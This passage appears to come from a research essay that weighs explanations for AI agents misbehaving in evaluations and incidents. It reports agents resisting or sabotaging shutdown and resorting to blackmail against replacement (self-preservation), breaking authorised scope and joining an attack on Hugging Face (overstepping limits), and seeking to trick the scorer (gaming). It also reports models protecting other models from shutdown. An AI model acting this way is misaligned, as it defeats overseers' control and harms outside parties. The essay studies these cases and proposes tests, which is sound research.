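These results rule out the simplest version of the fixed-objective model. If Opus 4.8 valued only the flag, a stated scope would have made no difference, and it would have submitted the flag in about 81 per cent of those runs instead of 9.4 per cent. The agents behave more as if their objective also included a penalty for breaking the scope that only sometimes deters them. But a penalty doesn't explain the 46 runs in which the agent obtained the flag by a forbidden act and then didn't submit it, because an agent that had already incurred the penalty would lose nothing more by submitting. Caldwell and colleagues often saw agents recognise that they had left the scope and then look for a permitted route until they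 ran out of turns, which looks more like an attempt to correct a mistake.

Ambiguity explains fewer of the breaches than one might expect. Across all eight models, breach rates were only 0.4 points lower with the informal message than with the formal document, well within the margin of error. Opus 4.8 may be an exception, since it broke the scope 11.1 points more often with the informal message, but 30 exercises are too few to be sure about one model. The limits also left some room for interpretation. Five human experts reviewed 100 runs from these exercises and were unanimous in only 68 cases about whether the agent had broken the scope.

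*ScopeBench* can't show that closing the permitted route raises the breach rate, because none of its exercises has a permitted route. Caldwell and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit on how often an agent would commit a breach if it had one, and they plan exercises that offer both a permitted route and a forbidden one. The flags also make the exercises look like a game, and an agent that notices this might be more careful than usual or less.

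The results do not support the idea that breaches simply increase with ability. Opus 4.8 found the flag more often than Sonnet 4.6 when it had no restrictions, but it broke the scope less than half as often.

### Asking models how they would pursue a goal

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tests directly whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue convergent sub-goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking, running copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as instrumental behaviour.

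*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the benchmark to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its later training. The model learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards correct answers on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding.

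| Stage of training | Answers showing instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5 per cent after training on example answers to 22.4 per cent at the end of training. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't steadily increase this behaviour, at least in these models. But the rewards were for correct answers to short problems, and staying switched on or gaining resources doesn't help make a proof correct. An agent that learned only to pursue those rewards would have no reason to acquire such sub-goals, so the fall is compatible with the fixed-objective model.

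The measurements are also uncertain. A second judging model agreed with the first on 69 per cent of answers on average and on only 55 per cent at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also cut every answer off at 1,024 tokens, so if later training made the model reason at greater length, the cutoff might have come before the model stated its plan.

InstrumentalEval also measures a model's written answers rather than its actions. One prompt, about a climate conference that some sceptics plan to attend, asks the model to include steps "that humans may not immediately notice" and asks whether it would consider subtle approaches. A model that proposes a covert plan in reply may just be answering the question. Alparslan and colleagues labelled the prompts by whether they used harmful language, mentioned a social benefit or presented people as an obstacle, and found that these features explained about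 15 per cent of the variation in scores. Imitation could still account for much of the remaining variation, because such labels would only partly detect it.

### Switching a model off during a task

The experiments in Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) come closest to setting C. Palisade gave language models a series of simple mathematics problems and told them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still sometimes resisted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied with that instruction, and Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, even without it.

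Google DeepMind's interpretability team offered a simpler explanation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). The user had asked the model both to solve the problems and to let the shutdown go ahead, without making clear which mattered more. The team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version. It counted the model as complying only if its next act let the shutdown happen, so even looking at a file first counted as failure.

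| What the team told the model, or changed | Gemini 2.5 Pro complies |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Warned in advance and told to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Told that the shutdown comes before every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The two clear instructions and the later shutdown also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

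The last row matches the third prediction of the fixed-objective model. Once the agent has submitted its answers, continuing to run adds nothing to the task, so it has no reason to resist shutdown. But a later shutdown also removes the conflict between the instructions, so if ambiguity caused the resistance, we would expect the same result. The experiment is evidence against a strong drive to survive for its own sake, which should have appeared when the agent expected a replacement or after it had finished its work.

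Readers of the DeepMind post disagreed about how much this explained away. One argued that the theory of convergent sub-goals predicts that a model will resist a shutdown in order to finish a task, and that a clear instruction merely outweighs the reason to resist. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing a narrow kind of convergence, in which the model resists because of the task in hand, from a general tendency to preserve itself in any setting. He thought that the narrow kind and instruction-following together fully explained the results. However, the narrow kind is the one that matters for modelling an agent with a narrow objective, since the report agent in setting C writes to the technicians despite having no general wish to survive.

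Another reader doubted that the warning was ambiguous, arguing that a pupil told by a teacher to let go of the pen if someone tried to take it during a quiz would not hide it. The researchers answered that an escape room was a better comparison, because a sudden announcement there might be part of the puzzle. They had some evidence for this, since in 89 per cent of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its written reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge.

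Palisade also tried clearer prompts, which reduced resistance to shutdown but did not end it. The model codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47 per cent of runs when told to allow it even if the task was unfinished. The DeepMind team tested Palisade's clearer prompts in its own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than the team's prompts. Two instructions that a person would probably read in the same way can therefore affect a model differently. Ambiguity explains this only if it includes any wording that is unclear to a model, which makes the explanation hard to test.

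Palisade also told models that they would "never run again" after the shutdown, and every model it tested resisted more. The warning doesn't change the mathematics, so the fixed-objective model can't explain the increase, while imitation or a preference for survival could. But one reader rewrote the prompt so that the model earned points for shutting down once a notice had arrived. Adding a similar warning to that version made no appreciable difference, which suggests that the models were mostly trying to complete whatever seemed to count as the task. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may respond differently to the same reasons.

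### Acts that bring the task no benefit

Some results are hard to explain if the agent cares only about its task. According to Rauba and colleagues, experiments by Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that models in simulated companies avoided misaligned acts only when they faced neither a goal conflict nor a threat of replacement. A reader of the DeepMind post quoted Anthropic's account of one version, in which a better-performing system with the same goals was about to replace the model. Most models still resorted to blackmail to prevent this, even though the new system would have continued their work.

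The theory could still explain these cases if the models held wrong or sceptical beliefs. Some models wrote that they couldn't verify the new system's goals, and a model that expected a worse successor would have an instrumental reason to stay. Others claimed that self-preservation was critical without first raising such doubts. Anthropic suspected a mixture of an inherent desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the setup.

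Imitation explains a related finding more easily. Fortune (2026) reported a University of California study which found that AI models sometimes act to keep other models running, and do so more often when they know other models are there. Protecting another system from shutdown doesn't help a model finish its own task. The researchers suggested that the models may have learned from human writing how people protect those they care about, though they also considered that the models might be reluctant to harm other agents in general.

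Malenfant's game is the only experiment covered so far that varied the gain in measured steps. In that game, GPT-5.6 Sol followed its own payoff closely, while Fable 5 often did not. The fixed-objective model may therefore fit one agent well and another badly, even when both face the same choice.

### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been working separately on a cybersecurity test communicated with one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' records over six days at OpenAI for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the report that the reason agents gave most often for joining the attack was to learn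 how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it.

This case favours the fixed-objective explanation. Understanding the scorer is useful only to an agent that wants a good score, and many agents couldn't get one by the permitted method. A reader in the online discussion of the report cites its estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets were impossible to exploit in the intended way. The agent that first set up the shared message board had concluded that it couldn't complete its own task legitimately. Agents that had already found a way to obtain the answers had a further reason to interfere with the scorer, because they mistakenly thought it would disqualify them for doing so. Ambiguity is a less likely explanation, since the test's instructions reportedly said that unintended approaches would fail.

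The models explain less well why some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the others. Agents that believed they had no chance of passing lost nothing by this, but an objective limited to their own score would give them no reason to help. An agent's written reasoning also may not reveal why it acted, and the investigators relied heavily on a model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series to read the records. According to a reader who quoted the report, that model sometimes played down what the agents had done.

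The other case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It reported on 28 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's figures that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Socket adds that the system card, OpenAI's safety document for the model, also describes independent evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated attacks. If all these results are right, Astra showed restraint in one setting but not in another. The fixed-objective model would predict this if leaving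 the scope helped the agent more in one setting than in the other.

IT Brief UK reports that the institute attributed out-of-scope behaviour in its testing to an agent's persistent pursuit of its assigned objective. This again supports modelling the agent as having a fixed objective. One test would be to give the agent an equally good route that is permitted. If the explanation is right, the agent should then leave its scope much less often.

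An earlier UK AISI evaluation gives more support to ambiguity as an explanation. The institute reviewed 122 runs and found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The agents had live internet access, but according to OpenAI's account of the evaluation, nobody had told them explicitly how they could and couldn't use it. UK AISI named this as a possible contributing cause. The missing rule can't be the whole explanation, because Sol acted while looking for a way to reach the flag, and so had something to gain.

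### A test that separates the explanations

The manager could design a better test by changing one thing at a time. In the first runs, she would authorise her agent to seek access to the database, as *ScopeBench* does in its unrestricted condition. If the agent rarely gets access even with permission, a low breach rate in later runs will be weak evidence of its restraint.

She would then forbid access and vary the gain from seeking it, while keeping the instructions the same. Working directly might succeed with probability 0.85, 0.75 or 0.60, depending on how many figures are missing, while seeking access always gives 0.87. The report and the rule conflict in all three cases, so if ambiguity alone explained the breaches, the breach rate would be about the same in each. A noisy agent with β = 10 that ignores the rule would seek access 55, 77 and 94 per cent of the time. A perfect maximiser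 with a penalty of 0.20 for breaking the rule would seek access only in the last case. A rise in the breach rate, whether gradual or sudden, would therefore support a fixed objective, and a flat rate would count against it.

Next she would hold the gain at 0.27 and change only the clarity of the rule. One version might ask the agent to avoid troubling other departments. The other would say that it must not seek access even if the report fails, and that this rule comes first. A large fall in breaches would show that the wording mattered, but not that the agent had no instrumental reason to seek access, because an agent that values obedience would also stop. She would have to rerun all three levels of gain under the clear rule. If breaches still become more common as the gain rises, the clearer wording has weakened the reason without removing it.

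To check for imitation, she could use setting C and describe the same switch-off once as routine maintenance and once as the agent's permanent deletion. Either would end work on the report at the same moment and with the same probability, so an agent that cares only about the report should respond the same way to both. More resistance to deletion would point to imitation or to a wish to survive. If she repeated the comparison after the agent had delivered the report, any remaining resistance couldn't be serving the task.

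Plain errors should occur at about the same rate whatever the gain, and less often if she asks the agent to repeat the rule before it starts. That request also draws attention to the rule, as the added remark did in Ward and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4, so she should use it in a separate set of runs.

A researcher would need about 120 independent runs in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in breaches from 30 to 15 per cent, and repeating the same task many times doesn't make the runs independent. She should also score what the agent did, not just whether the report arrived, and have people who don't know which condition each record came from check a sample.

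The same method would work on real incidents if investigators could run the models involved. Wijk and colleagues could only read the records of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from research use. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents and open the most serious to deeper investigation of the agents' motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. With access to the model, investigators could run the same test in a sealed environment, once with the impossible tasks and once with only solvable ones, to see whether the model took an interest in the scorer even when it could solve every task.
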